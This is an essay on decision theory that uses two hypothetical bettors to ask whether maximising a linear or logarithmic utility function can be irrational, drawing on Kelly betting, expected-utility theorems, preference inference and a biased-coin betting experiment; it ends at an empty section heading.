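# Can an agent be irrational for maximising an unusual utility function?

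## Two bettors and a charge of irrationality

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its choices will lead to. An agent is anything that has preferences and acts on them. In expected utility theory, the leading account, a utility function assigns each possible outcome a number that represents how strongly the agent prefers it to other outcomes. A rule then ranks the agent's options by the outcomes they might lead to. Philosophers and economists have argued about the rule for most of a century. A separate question is whether an agent can also be mistaken in how it values things. People who answer yes often have in mind an agent that pursues exactly what it values and ends up with almost nothing.

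### The game

Suppose a player can take a bet that they win with probability 60%. A win doubles the stake and a loss wipes it out. The player decides how much to stake and may keep betting as long as they have money.

Two agents, Linda and Logan, start with £100 each. Linda has linear utility, so each extra pound is worth the same to her however many she already has. Logan has log utility. His utility is the logarithm of his money, so each doubling is worth the same to him, and going from £100 to £200 is worth as much as going from £1 million to £2 million. To keep the example simple, neither of them cares about anything else. They get no pleasure from playing and have no plans for the money.

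Linda stakes all her money on every round. She eventually loses a round and has nothing left to bet, and her chance of surviving even ten rounds is about 0.6%. Logan stakes 20% of whatever he has, and over many rounds his funds grow. Many people who compare the two conclude that Linda's utility function is a mistake, because it makes her want money in a way that leads to having none.

A similar reaction appears in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a decision theory textbook. In its example, an investor can put money into startups that each have a 20% chance of paying back ten times the investment and otherwise pay nothing. Investing everything doubles the investor's money on average, but according to the book anyone would be "mad" to do it, because an investor who does so ten times in a row has about a one in ten million chance of avoiding bankruptcy. The book presents this as a difficulty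 for the rule of maximising expected utility, whereas Linda's critics blame her utility function. An investor with Logan's function would follow the same rule but put only about 11% of his funds into each startup, so the ruin results from combining the rule with linear utility, not from the rule alone.

### One calculation for each bettor

The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility.

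Linda's utility can be the number of pounds she holds. If she stakes all £100, she has a 60% chance of £200 and a 40% chance of nothing, so her expected utility is 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 0 = 120. Keeping her money gives 100. Each pound she stakes adds 20p to the average, so she does best by staking everything.

Logan's utility is the natural logarithm of his money. Staking £20 leaves him with £120 or £80. His expected utility is 0.6 × ln(120) + 0.4 × ln(80), or about 4.625, if he bets, and ln(100), or about 4.605, if he stays out.

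| Stake out of £100 | Linda's expected utility | Logan's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 4.605 |
| £20 | 104 | 4.625 |
| £50 | 110 | 4.571 |
| £100 | 120 | minus infinity |

Logan's column peaks at exactly 20%. If he stakes a fraction *f* of his funds, the bet changes his expected utility by 0.6 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.4 ln(1 − *f*). As *f* increases, the first term rises at the rate 0.6/(1 + *f*) and the second falls at the rate 0.4/(1 − *f*), and these rates are equal when *f* is 0.2. The bottom row is explained by the logarithm, which falls without limit as money approaches zero, so no prize, however large, would induce Logan to accept any chance of having nothing.

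So far Logan looks like the sensible one, but his caution depends on being free to choose his stake. Suppose that he has only £1, that pennies can't be split, and that someone offers him a take-it-or-leave-it bet of his 99p against £20.55, with the usual 60% chance of winning. Counting his money in pence, keeping the pound gives him a utility of ln(100), or 4.6052. The bet has an expected utility of 0.4 × ln(1) + 0.6 × ln(2,155), or 4.6053. He would much rather stake about 58p for a proportionally smaller prize, but he doesn't have that option, so he accepts. If he wins, the next offer is £21.54 against £3,573.85, and he accepts that too. This can go on, with the prizes growing extremely fast, until he loses a round and has one penny left, which he will not risk.

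A single bet is enough to make it likely that Logan ends up stuck. If he has £1, he will accept a 60% chance of being left with a penny, provided the other 40% leaves him with any amount over £1,000.

The bets that leave Logan with a penny are much stranger than Linda's, whoever offers them has to know roughly how much he has, and the trick relies on there being a smallest coin. Still, he knows all this when he accepts, just as Linda knows what will probably happen to her. Anyone who treats her ruin as proof that her utility function is defective has to explain why Logan's losses don't prove the same about his.

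### Why a curved function makes an agent cautious

An agent is risk-averse in money if it prefers a certain sum to any gamble that pays the same sum on average. Linda is not risk-averse, since she is indifferent between keeping £100 and taking an even chance of £50 or £150. Logan turns that gamble down because his utility function is logarithmic, and a logarithm is concave, meaning that it rises steeply at first and then flattens out. From £100, winning £50 adds 0.41 to his utility, while losing £50 takes away 0.69.

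The idea goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, repeats his example of a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. A rich man does well to buy it for 9,000 ducats, but a pauper does not. The odds and prizes are the same for both, so the difference must lie in what the ducats are worth to each.

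If an agent maximises expected utility and avoids gambles over money, its utility function is concave, and the theory has no other way to represent its caution. Some philosophers find this unsatisfactory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's companion entry on the theory's rivals, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), describes two coffee drinkers who would both take one cup for certain over a coin toss between two cups and none. The first cannot tolerate a second cup. The second would enjoy it as much as the first cup but dislikes giving up a guaranteed minimum. The theory has to describe both drinkers with the same curve, which seems wrong.

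Matthew Rabin's calibration theorem of 2000, which the same entry reports, makes a related difficulty precise. If an agent that maximises expected utility would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth, it must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum. Hardly anyone is that timid, so the utility curve probably does not fully explain human caution. The theorem does not apply to Logan, because he refuses the smaller bet only while he has less than 1,100 units of the currency. He and Linda maximise expected utility by construction, so their utility functions, his curved and hers straight, fully determine their attitudes to risk.

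*Weird Things About Money*, an essay on betting and utility, argues that a logarithmic utility function is allowable because it breaks none of the conditions that expected utility theory places on preferences. People often suspect that such a function is irrational, since a bolder agent can sell insurance to a cautious one and profit on average, which can make caution look like a waste of money. But Logan pays for steadiness as other people pay for heating. A theorem from 1944 states the theory's conditions and what follows from them.

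### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

Earlier writers such as Jeremy Bentham took utility to be an amount of pleasure. By the early twentieth century, the economist Vilfredo Pareto and others had come to doubt that anybody could measure it. They argued that an observer can see only that a person picks tea over coffee and coffee over milk. Those choices show how she ranks the drinks, but they give no reason to say that tea is worth 3 to her rather than 100.

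A ranking of outcomes is not enough to determine which act maximises expected utility. The Stanford entry on expected utility shows this with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. She would most like to stay dry without the umbrella, then to stay dry with it, and would least like to get wet. If these outcomes score 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, by 5 to 4. If they score 8, 4 and 2, their order is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home has the higher expected utility, by 4.4 to 4.

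Frank Ramsey saw in 1926 that choices between gambles provide the missing information, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version of the idea in 1944. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out their method, which assigns a utility of 0 to one outcome and 1 to a better one. For anything in between, there is a gamble on those two outcomes that the agent regards as exactly as good. Its utility is the probability of the better outcome in that gamble.

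The method can distinguish Linda from Logan with one question. Suppose £1 has utility 0 and £100 has utility 1, and we ask each of them what certain sum would be just as good as a coin toss between the two. Linda answers £50.50. Logan answers £10, because £10 is as many doublings above £1 as it is below £100. Each sum therefore has utility ½ for the agent who named it. Questions with other probabilities give the rest of Linda's line and Logan's curve.

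The method only works on consistent preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out which conditions preferences have to meet, for instance that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must not prefer C to A. They proved that an agent acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function if and only if its preferences meet all of these conditions.

The choice of unit and zero point remains free, as it does with temperature. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit and 20 is 68, so "twice as hot" means nothing on either scale, but the larger of two temperature differences is the same on both. Similarly, Logan will make exactly the same bets if he counts in pence instead of pounds, which moves his zero, or changes the base of his logarithm, which changes his unit. Linda's 120 in the table above is therefore not meaningfully more than Logan's 4.625, because the numbers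 rank options for one agent and have no common unit across two.

The theorem also doesn't restrict which utility function an agent has, except that every outcome must get a finite number. Linda's straight line qualifies, and so does Logan's curve for sums of a penny or more. Logan's curve doesn't qualify at zero, because his refusal to run even the tiniest risk of having nothing breaks one of the theorem's conditions. An agent that preferred less money to more could also qualify. The theorem therefore gives no grounds for calling Linda irrational.

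Several philosophers cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, including Jean Hampton and Lyle Zynda, have pointed out that an agent can choose as if it were maximising some utility function without really having that function. The same preferences also fit other descriptions, including some on which the agent has incoherent beliefs and does not maximise expected utility. This problem arises for any agent whose utility function an observer has to infer from its behaviour, but not for Linda and Logan, whose functions are given as part of the story.

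### "The utility function is not up for grabs"

Linda's defenders have a stock reply, which circulates among writers on the rationality forum LessWrong, that the utility function is not up for grabs. On this view, decision theory is about how to get what one wants, not what to want. A critic who urges Linda to become more like Logan implies that she would be better off, and it is reasonable to ask by what measure. By her own measure, staking £20 is worth 104 and staking everything is worth 120, so adopting Logan's function would make her do worse at the only thing she cares about.

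The saying matters most when changing the utility function would be convenient. In the St. Petersburg game, which Nicolas Bernoulli described in 1713, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and pays the player $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. The average payment is infinite, so Linda would give up everything she has for a ticket. Logan would not, but he would if the prizes grew fast enough. One remedy is to require that utility functions have a ceiling, which Vann McGee argued for in 1999, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A believer in the saying will answer that if Linda values every pound alike, a ceiling doesn't solve her problem, because it describes someone with different preferences. That answer seems right as far as it goes, but it assumes that no independent argument could show limitless wants to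 be defective, and McGee's side disputes that assumption.

The slogan allows that agents can be wrong about what they want, since people often misdescribe their own preferences and can learn better. It does not cover preferences that contradict one another, because an agent with those has no utility function. It is compatible with preferences changing through age, habit or experience. And it concerns only whether an agent is irrational to have an aim, not whether the aim is decent.

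The saying's wording has caused confusion. On the discussion page of its LessWrong wiki entry (PeerInfinity, Davis and DanielLC, 2009), DanielLC objected that it had things backwards, because evidence and prior beliefs together dictate what one should now believe, while people may have whatever utility function they like, so the function is the part that *is* up for grabs. The disagreement is mostly verbal. People who use the saying agree that agents are free to differ in what they value. They mean that nobody may replace the function in the middle of an argument because it has led to an unwelcome conclusion. Davis grouped the saying with another LessWrong maxim, that rational agents should win. Linda's critics could quote that maxim against her, since she ends up with nothing, but it helps them only if winning means having money at the end, and a utility function specifies what counts as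 winning.

### Four places to go wrong

Someone could still criticise the beliefs, planning, consistency of preferences, or aims of either Linda or Logan. Evidence for one of these criticisms is often not evidence for another.

A fault in beliefs is the easiest to picture. Suppose the evidence puts the chance of winning at 45%, but Linda thinks it is 60% because she has just won three times in a row. Each pound she stakes returns 90p on average. She is making a bad bet by her own standards, and better information about the odds would fix this without any change to her utility function.

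*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calls an agent myopic if it treats each choice as if it were the only one it will ever face, and sophisticated if it first works out what it is likely to do later. An agent that badly wants to keep betting has planned poorly if it takes the penny gamble without noticing that a loss would end the betting, even if its beliefs about the odds are flawless.

Preferences can also be inconsistent. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea might pay a penny for each swap and end up with the original drink, three pence poorer. No utility function represents such preferences, so the charge of irrationality does not depend on disliking what the agent wants.

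The last complaint is about aims. A critic might accept that an agent has accurate beliefs, a sound plan and consistent preferences, and still think it foolish to care about money the way Linda or Logan does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, scholars usually accept rational criticism of a preference only if it is inconsistent with other preferences or, combined with the agent's beliefs, leads to inconsistent conclusions. Followers of David Hume hold this as a principle, but other philosophers think that even basic aims can be mistaken. Of the four complaints, this is the only one about the utility function, and it is also the most disputed.

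These distinctions give an order of checks, but applying them requires first knowing what the agent maximises. If Logan cares only about the logarithm of his funds after each bet, he chose correctly and had bad luck when he lost his 99p. If he also wanted to be able to play again the next day, he may have planned badly, or the logarithm may never have correctly described what he wanted. An onlooker who sees only the bet and the remaining penny cannot tell which of these is true.

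## Working out what the agent is maximising

Logan's utility could be the logarithm of the cash he is betting with, of everything he owns, or of everything he will ever earn. He might care about the total after the next bet or the total when he retires. Whether a bet is right for him can depend on which of these utility functions he has, so a critic has to settle which one it is.

### Which money counts, and when

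*Kelly Criterion is for Cowards*, a blog post from 2026, shows how much depends on the choice of assets. A rich eccentric offers a player an even-money bet on two fair coins. The player loses her stake if both land heads and doubles it otherwise, so she has a 75% chance of winning. If she maximises the expected logarithm of her present funds, she should stake half of them. This is also the Kelly stake, the share that makes one's funds grow fastest in the long run.

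According to the post, most people find that stake alarmingly high, but its author thinks it is too low for most readers. Under log utility of present funds, an empty account is infinitely bad. But a young doctor with a little student debt has decades of salary ahead of her, and probably relatives who would take her in, so her position is not infinitely bad.

Suppose that her future earnings are worth a fraction *e* of her present funds, and that she maximises the expected logarithm of their sum. If she stakes a fraction *f* of her present funds, her expected utility is 0.75 ln(1 + *e* + *f*) + 0.25 ln(1 + *e* − *f*), plus a constant. This is highest when *f* = 0.5(1 + *e*). She therefore stakes half of her lifetime wealth, but the whole stake has to come from her present funds. The same reasoning applies to the 60% bet that Linda and Logan play, with 0.2 in place of 0.5.

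| Future earnings compared with present funds | Stake on the 75% bet | Stake on the 60% bet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% |
| One fifth | 60% | 24% |
| Equal | 100% | 40% |
| Four times as large | 100% | 100% |

Linda would stake 100% on both bets. So if someone puts all her money on the two coins, an onlooker can't tell whether she values every pound equally, as Linda does, or every doubling of her lifetime wealth equally. Offering her the 60% bet might help, but not if she is at the start of a lucrative career.

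In the discussion under the post, one reader objected that people do value wealth roughly logarithmically, and that the mistake is to leave out their future earnings. The author replied that including those earnings shifts the logarithm to the left, which is equivalent to using a flatter curve. This is correct for bets on present funds, so two people can agree about every such bet a player will make and still disagree about whether she is more willing to take risks or has more wealth once her future earnings are counted.

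Counting future earnings can make a large difference. The author asks readers to imagine choosing between keeping only $10,000 of their wealth and tossing a coin to keep either $100 or $1 million. For someone who maximises the expected logarithm of what is left, the two options are equally good. If she also counts $100,000 of future earnings, the coin toss is as good as keeping about $232,000. Another reader pointed out that future earnings are not cash, and that people might be more careful if they were staking those earnings themselves. The adjustment shrinks with age. The author accepts that a 65-year-old whose savings are ten times her remaining earnings should bet roughly as if the savings were all she had.

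Even a series of bets may not identify the function. A player whose utility is −1/*W*, where *W* is her total wealth, is more cautious than Logan would be with the same wealth, because her utility curve flattens faster than a logarithm. But if her future earnings are worth 87% of her present funds, she will stake 50% of them on the 75% bet and 19% on the 60% bet. Logan, with no future earnings, would stake 50% and 20% of his funds.

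The date by which the agent needs the money can matter just as much. Suppose a tenant has £100, will lose her flat unless she has £200 by midnight, and cares about nothing else. If she has time for only one round of the 60% game, she should stake everything, for a 60% chance of keeping the flat. If she has the whole evening, small stakes are much better, and betting £10 at a time gives her a 98% chance of reaching £200 before she runs out. Her utility function is the same in both cases, but a friend who saw only the single large bet would think she was like Linda, while one who watched her make small bets all evening would think she was more careful than Logan, who would have opened with £20. A reader of the blog post suggested that many people's utility also rises steeply around certain sums, such as the amount that would let them retire or stop living from one payday to the next.

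### Everything maximises something

All of these functions depend on money. If a defender may choose a function of anything, no behaviour is irrational. Katja Grace (2021), summarising an argument by the AI researcher Rohin Shah, gives the example of a creature that lies on the ground twitching, which maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to making exactly those movements. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that, for any agent, some utility function ranks what the agent has actually done above every other possible history.

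*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) discusses the example of a stone that wants cheese. Nothing the stone could do would get it any cheese, so it is already doing as well as it can, and a careless definition of goal-directedness would count it as pursuing cheese.

Linda's defenders should not rely on this kind of argument, because it would equally excuse someone who wins a bet and burns the money. We could then learn nothing about whether an agent chose well from the fact that it maximises its utility function. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) connects the problem with assigning utility to whole histories of action. If utility depends only on how much money an agent ends up with, plenty of behaviour fits no utility function. Similarly, economists who use Afriat's theorem to test shoppers for consistency assume that utility depends only on the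 goods in the basket. How finely outcomes may be described is disputed, and the philosopher John Broome would allow only distinctions that it is rational to care about.

A practical safeguard is to specify the utility function before looking at the behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) does this for a mouse, with a utility of +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. The method measures how well that function predicts what the mouse does, allowing for every level of competence from hopeless to perfect. It excludes the stone, since an agent scores zero for a function it cannot affect. But a mouse that avoids the cheese as reliably as possible scores as high as one that always finds it, because neither pattern looks accidental.

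Standard economics infers people's preferences from their choices and calls them revealed preferences, but it too needs restrictions on what those preferences could be. Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), imagine a woman who always chooses cake over a painful death. She might still be happiest if somebody imposed the death on her, if she minds it only when she has an alternative. Asking her wouldn't settle the matter, since asking gives her an alternative. Nobody believes this about her, but that is because of common sense about people, since her choices don't rule it out.

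### Strange aims or bad planning

Even if everyone agrees to consider only money, there are at least two explanations for why a real gambler stakes all she has. She may want pounds, like Linda, and be good at getting them, or she may have Logan's utility function and be terrible at acting on it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied this ambiguity in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* because they wanted machines to be able to learn what people want by watching them. They describe an agent as having two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores each action in each situation and serves as the agent's utility function. The planner turns those scores into behaviour, and includes all of the agent's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

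Any reward function can fit any behaviour, because for any behaviour there is a planner (a rule that turns rewards into actions) that produces it regardless of the reward. Watching the agent for longer does not help, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every possible situation.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out absurd planners of that sort. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates a planner and a reward function, and some absurd explanations do very well on this measure. In one, the agent wants nothing and just follows its routine. In another, the agent always takes the action with the highest immediate score, and whatever it in fact does scores 1, as with the twitching creature. A third reverses the second, so that the agent hates what it does and always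 picks the action it hates most. Given a program for the behaviour itself, each of these explanations needs only a few more lines of code.

Sensible explanations of an agent's behaviour can also be reversed. Suppose a gambler wants money and pursues it skilfully. If we reverse both her reward, so that she wants to be poor, and her planner, so that she always does what is worst by her own standards, she will place exactly the same bets. The reversed explanation needs an extra minus sign or two, which is too small a difference in simplicity to establish what somebody wants.

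These results hold for programming languages in which such basic operations are short to write. They may not hold in a contrived language where a single symbol stands for the sensible explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most people would accept is much more complex than the absurd ones. They point out that it would have to include details such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of the case is weaker, because human behaviour is complicated and a long list of aims and biases might still be the shortest way to generate it. Similar reasoning would also suggest that physicists cannot use simplicity to separate the laws of nature from the conditions the universe started in, which few people would accept. But the example of the reversed gambler does not depend on the conjecture,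 and it is enough to show that an observer cannot tell from simplicity alone whether an agent has odd aims or plans badly.

An observer may do better by looking at how the agent decides. In an example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular tens, and Bob is betting with great confidence. Alice stays in. She may want to win his money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he holds the tens. The two aims are exact opposites in this hand, but they lead to the same action. If we could read her decision procedure and knew what each part of it represented, we would see whether she was calculating from the cards or from Bob's manner.

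With a real Alice, we would wait for a hand in which she had seen Bob's cards. That usually works, but only because we assume she can then act on what she wants.

### What an observer has to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann call such background beliefs normative assumptions. These assumptions concern which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and they cannot be learned from observation alone. People judge one another's aims and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share many of these assumptions.

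Economists and computer scientists who estimate preferences from data have to make their assumptions explicit. Rawat and Rust (2026) review the options in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They note that one can always fit an agent's behaviour perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. But two reward functions that fit the old behaviour equally well can predict different behaviour when the environment changes, so an observer who picked the wrong one may mispredict what the agent does next.

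Researchers often assume that the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities. This is reasonable in a laboratory where the experimenter announces the odds and people can watch the results, but much less so for somebody choosing shares.

Alternatively, an observer can take the aim as known and work out the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that assumes a server wants only to win the game, and infers from the direction of the serves how likely the server thinks each one is to succeed. The rules of the sport and the way players earn their living support that assumption. Researchers often make the weaker assumption that they know the reward for just one action in each situation, but Rawat and Rust warn that this is "far from innocuous". If a researcher assumes that sitting out a bet is worth nothing to a player who finds it tedious, the estimates for every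 other action will be wrong, even though the model fits the data perfectly.

Researchers can also assume a particular formula, such as a logarithm, and estimate only a few numbers in it. They often justify the formula mainly by the fact that it makes the calculation manageable. But assuming the wrong formula can make an unusual utility function look like error. For example, most observers would take the player with utility −1/*W* for a slightly careless player with log utility, based on her two stakes.

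Watching the agent under different conditions is better supported, because an experimenter can arrange it. Rawat and Rust report a proof that two environments are enough to determine the rewards, apart from a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. But the proof assumes a known kind of planner, so it does not help with somebody who may be planning badly in both environments. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows exactly which departures from the standard models of a planner lead to false conclusions about the reward.

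Another approach is to assume that people choose well in some easy cases and use those to interpret the rest. Elliott (2017), in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*, proved that an agent can have well-defined utilities even if its beliefs are incoherent and it often fails to maximise expected utility, as long as it succeeds over a limited class of gambles. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes a related method that uses cases where people's aims are known to learn how they turn aims into actions. Both approaches depend on choosing suitable cases, such as a coin toss between two prizes, where people are plausibly competent, rather than a pension plan.

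Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, make the least demanding assumptions, which are that a person prefers more money to less and that her taste for money does not depend on how a coin lands. These are often enough to expose a mistake. In an example from their 2007 article, a woman has just seen a fair coin land heads three times. She turns down a bet that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, and takes one that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. Both bets give her an even chance of $120, but the one she refused pays $90 otherwise, and the one she took pays only $85. After three tails she makes the same mistake with heads and tails swapped, and if she has seen no flips she chooses correctly.

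She evidently thinks that a coin that has landed one way several times is due to land the other way, a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy. A determined defender could say instead that she enjoys betting on a change, but the gambler's fallacy also explains her other choices. Suppose that after six heads she arranges to get blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, and that after six tails she wants the opposite. If she thinks the coin is due to change, we can infer that she prefers blueberries, which we couldn't do if she just liked certain combinations of coin flips and prizes.

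### Betting on tails

In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2016) describe an experiment in which these assumptions are easy to defend. They gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin. Most of the players were economics and finance students or young professionals at finance firms. Haghani and Dewey told them in the instructions, in bold type, that the coin had a 60% chance of landing heads. The software allowed about 300 bets, and players could stake any part of their balance on either side each time. At the end they received their balance, up to a maximum of $250. They knew there was a maximum, but learned the amount only if they placed a bet that would take them to it.

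Of the 61 players, 28% went bust, finishing with less than $2, and 21% reached the cap, which Haghani and Dewey counted as finishing with at least $200. The rest averaged $75. *Lessons from Betting on a Biased Coin* (2016), a version of the paper on the website of Haghani's investment firm, Elm Wealth, puts the total payout at $5,574, or about $91 a player. In simulations, a player who always bet the same share of the balance on heads, anywhere from 10% to 20%, had a 95% chance of reaching the cap.

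The bets on tails are better evidence of irrationality than the bankruptcies. Forty-one players (67%) bet on tails at least once, and 29 did so more than five times. Suppose that a player with $25 stakes $5. If she bets on heads, she has a 60% chance of ending up with $30 and a 40% chance of ending up with $20. Betting on tails reverses those chances. Linda and Logan would both choose heads, as would anyone else who prefers more money to less. Given the stated odds, a bet on tails is a dominated choice, meaning that an available alternative is better by the player's own preferences, whatever her attitude to risk.

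Eighteen players bet their entire balance on a single flip, but a large bet is not enough to show the same thing. With $25 left and time for one last flip, Linda should bet all of it on heads, and so should someone with log utility who has at least $100 in the bank. Haghani and Dewey remark that the players probably did not think of the $25 as all the money they had.

Staking everything on an early flip is harder to defend, even for Linda. If she knew about the cap, she could expect almost $240 from steady betting. Going from $25 to $250 by staking everything each time takes four wins in a row, which has a 13% chance. But if she thought the cap was astronomically high, staking everything would again be right for her. To judge the 18 players, an observer would need to know when they made the bet, what cap they expected and what else they owned. The observer wouldn't need this information for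 those who put everything on tails, because the same stake on heads would have been a better bet regardless.

Players who didn't believe the instructions might have an excuse for betting on tails, but only if their disbelief was strong, because someone who thinks the chance of heads is 55% should still never choose tails. When Haghani and Dewey asked afterwards, 75% of those who answered said they believed the coin favoured heads as stated. If everyone answered, only about 15 players disbelieved it, so at least 26 of the 41 who bet on tails accepted the odds.

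The timing of the tails bets also doesn't fit a sceptic. Thirteen players chose tails for more than a quarter of their bets, and they were more likely to bet on tails just after a run of heads, which ought to have made a sceptic more confident in heads. This looks more like the gambler's fallacy. If a player sincerely thinks that tails is due, she is mistaken about how coins work.

Half an hour is a long time to bet on the same side of a coin, so a player might choose tails out of boredom. Compared with heads, this costs her 40 cents on average for every dollar she stakes, so boredom is a better excuse for a one-cent bet than for a $20 bet. Curiosity about the coin is a weaker excuse, since she would see the same flip if she bet on heads. She also couldn't have been trying to leave early, because players had to stay for the full half hour even if they went bust.

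If boredom were the explanation, we would expect small bets on tails that weren't timed to follow runs of heads. A defender could reply that some players especially enjoy betting on tails after a run of heads, and enjoy it more when the stake is large, but any bet could be defended this way, just as the creature's twitching could be defended by giving it a utility function for twitching.

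## Does a poorer result show a mistake?

Linda's critics most often complain that she would be richer if she had Logan's utility function. In the 60% game, we can calculate how much richer she would be, and how often.

### Where the 20% stake comes from

Logan stakes 20% of his money because that maximises his expected utility, but a player can choose the same stake without having log utility. Suppose she wants her money to grow as fast as possible in the long run, and she stakes the same fraction *f* of it in every round. A win adds ln(1 + *f*) to the logarithm of her money, and a loss adds ln(1 − *f*). Over a long series she wins about 60% of the rounds, so the logarithm changes by an average of about 0.6 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.4 ln(1 − *f*) per round. She should choose the *f* that makes this average change largest.

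This is the same expression that Logan maximises, so she too should stake 20%. At that stake the expression equals 0.0201, so her money typically grows by about 2% a round. If she stakes more than about 39%, her money shrinks in the long run, even though each pound she stakes returns £1.20 on average. John Kelly published the general result in 1956.

The table shows what £1 turns into after 100 rounds, ignoring the need to round to whole pennies. A player has an even chance of doing at least as well as the median.

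| Stake in each round | Average result | Median result | Chance of ending with less than £1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £7.24 | £4.50 | 6% |
| 20% (Logan) | £50.50 | £7.49 | 18% |
| 40% | £2,200 | 78p | 54% |
| 100% (Linda) | £83 million | Nothing | Almost 100% |

Linda has money left only if she wins all 100 rounds, and the chance of that is about 6.5 in 10²³. She would then have about £1.27 × 10³⁰, and this one outcome accounts for her entire average. Logan's average is also a poor guide to what will happen to him, since he has only an 18% chance of reaching it.

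If Linda and Logan bet on the same 100 rounds, Logan is virtually certain to finish richer. But Linda cares about her average result, not how often she finishes richer, and copying Logan would reduce that average from £83 million to about £50.

### Asking Linda

Before the game starts, Linda would prefer her own chances of wealth on any future date to Logan's, because her average after *t* rounds is 1.2ᵗ and his is 1.04ᵗ. She also can't do better by staking everything at first and less later. The rounds are independent, so the average after several rounds is the product of the averages for each round, and she makes that product as large as possible by staking everything every time.

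If we asked her after she went bankrupt whether she regretted any of her bets, she would say that each was the best available given what she knew, and that she would be far richer if the last one had gone the other way. A critic might fairly object to calling a loss "bad luck" when she could foresee it with near certainty. But she took that near certainty into account when she chose, and thought the remaining chance was worth it.

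If the game goes on for ever, Logan will, with probability one, eventually have more money than Linda ever had. This is another complaint against Linda, but it compares his wealth on one date with hers on an earlier date. If she had kept winning until the day he overtook her record, she would have had far more than he did that day.

Some critics point out that if the game never ends, Linda is certain to go bankrupt and Logan's fortune grows without bound. But a game that never ends has no final moment at which to count the money. If we give it one, Linda's strategy is again better by her standards. For example, if the players toss a coin after each round to decide whether to continue, Linda's £1 becomes £1.50 on average by the end, and Logan's becomes £1.08.

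We could instead imagine infinitely many rounds played within a minute, with the first taking 30 seconds, the second 15, and so on. Linda's average rises with every round, yet she is certain to have nothing when the minute is up. If she wants money at the end of that minute, staking everything is a mistake by her own utility function, and she would do better to copy Logan. This doesn't show that she is wrong to value every pound equally, because that aim would have given her a reason to bet differently from the start. The example also depends on a game that nobody can play, and infinities of this sort cause problems for many utility functions.

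Linda may also look foolish because nobody could pay her prize for winning 100 rounds, which is vastly more than all the money in the world. If she knew that the other side could pay only £1,000 and she had plenty of time, she would bet in small amounts. Steady betting would likewise have suited a player with linear utility who knew about the $250 cap in Haghani and Dewey's experiment. Her critics' case needs a Linda who correctly believes that the prize is real, and it is hard to have reliable intuitions about such a person.

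### What Kelly betting guarantees

As the rounds go on, the probability approaches one that a player who always uses the Kelly stake will be ahead of anyone who faces the same bets and uses an essentially different strategy. If the Kelly stake is 20%, staking 10% every time is essentially different, but staking 10% for the first five rounds and 20% after that is not, because the early difference never grows.

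After 100 rounds Logan has only a 70% chance of being ahead of someone who stakes 10%, and it takes about a thousand rounds for the chance to reach 95%. If both are unlucky and win only 52 of the first 100 rounds, the cautious player has 90p left of her original pound and Logan has 29p. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance with the Geometric Mean Strategy* concludes that getting ahead can take a very long time with risky investments such as business ventures, though a moderate number of bets may be enough when the risk is low.

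A player could adopt the guarantee as her aim, wanting to be almost certain of ending up richer than if she had staked differently. In a long series of bets, this aim also gives her the best median result and the best result at any other fixed percentile. Her aim differs from Logan's, although they make the same bets in the 60% game. Suppose each of them gets a single chance at a bet that pays 10,000 times the stake but wins only 10% of the time. Logan would stake about 10% of his money, but she would stake nothing, because any stake has a 90% chance of leaving her poorer than staying out.

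Her aim is also hard to express as a utility function of money. It concerns how her strategy compares with others she might have used, and it leads to the same bets whether she counts her money in pounds or in logarithms of pounds.

Latané (1959) made an early case for choosing the strategy that is most likely to end up with at least as much wealth as any other. He called this a logical subgoal for someone who faces many choices and wants to be wealthy at the end of them, but admitted that it is less general than maximising expected utility. If a man gets one chance in his life to risk everything on a venture with enormous rewards, it doesn't help him to know that taking such risks often would almost certainly ruin him.

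### Samuelson's objection

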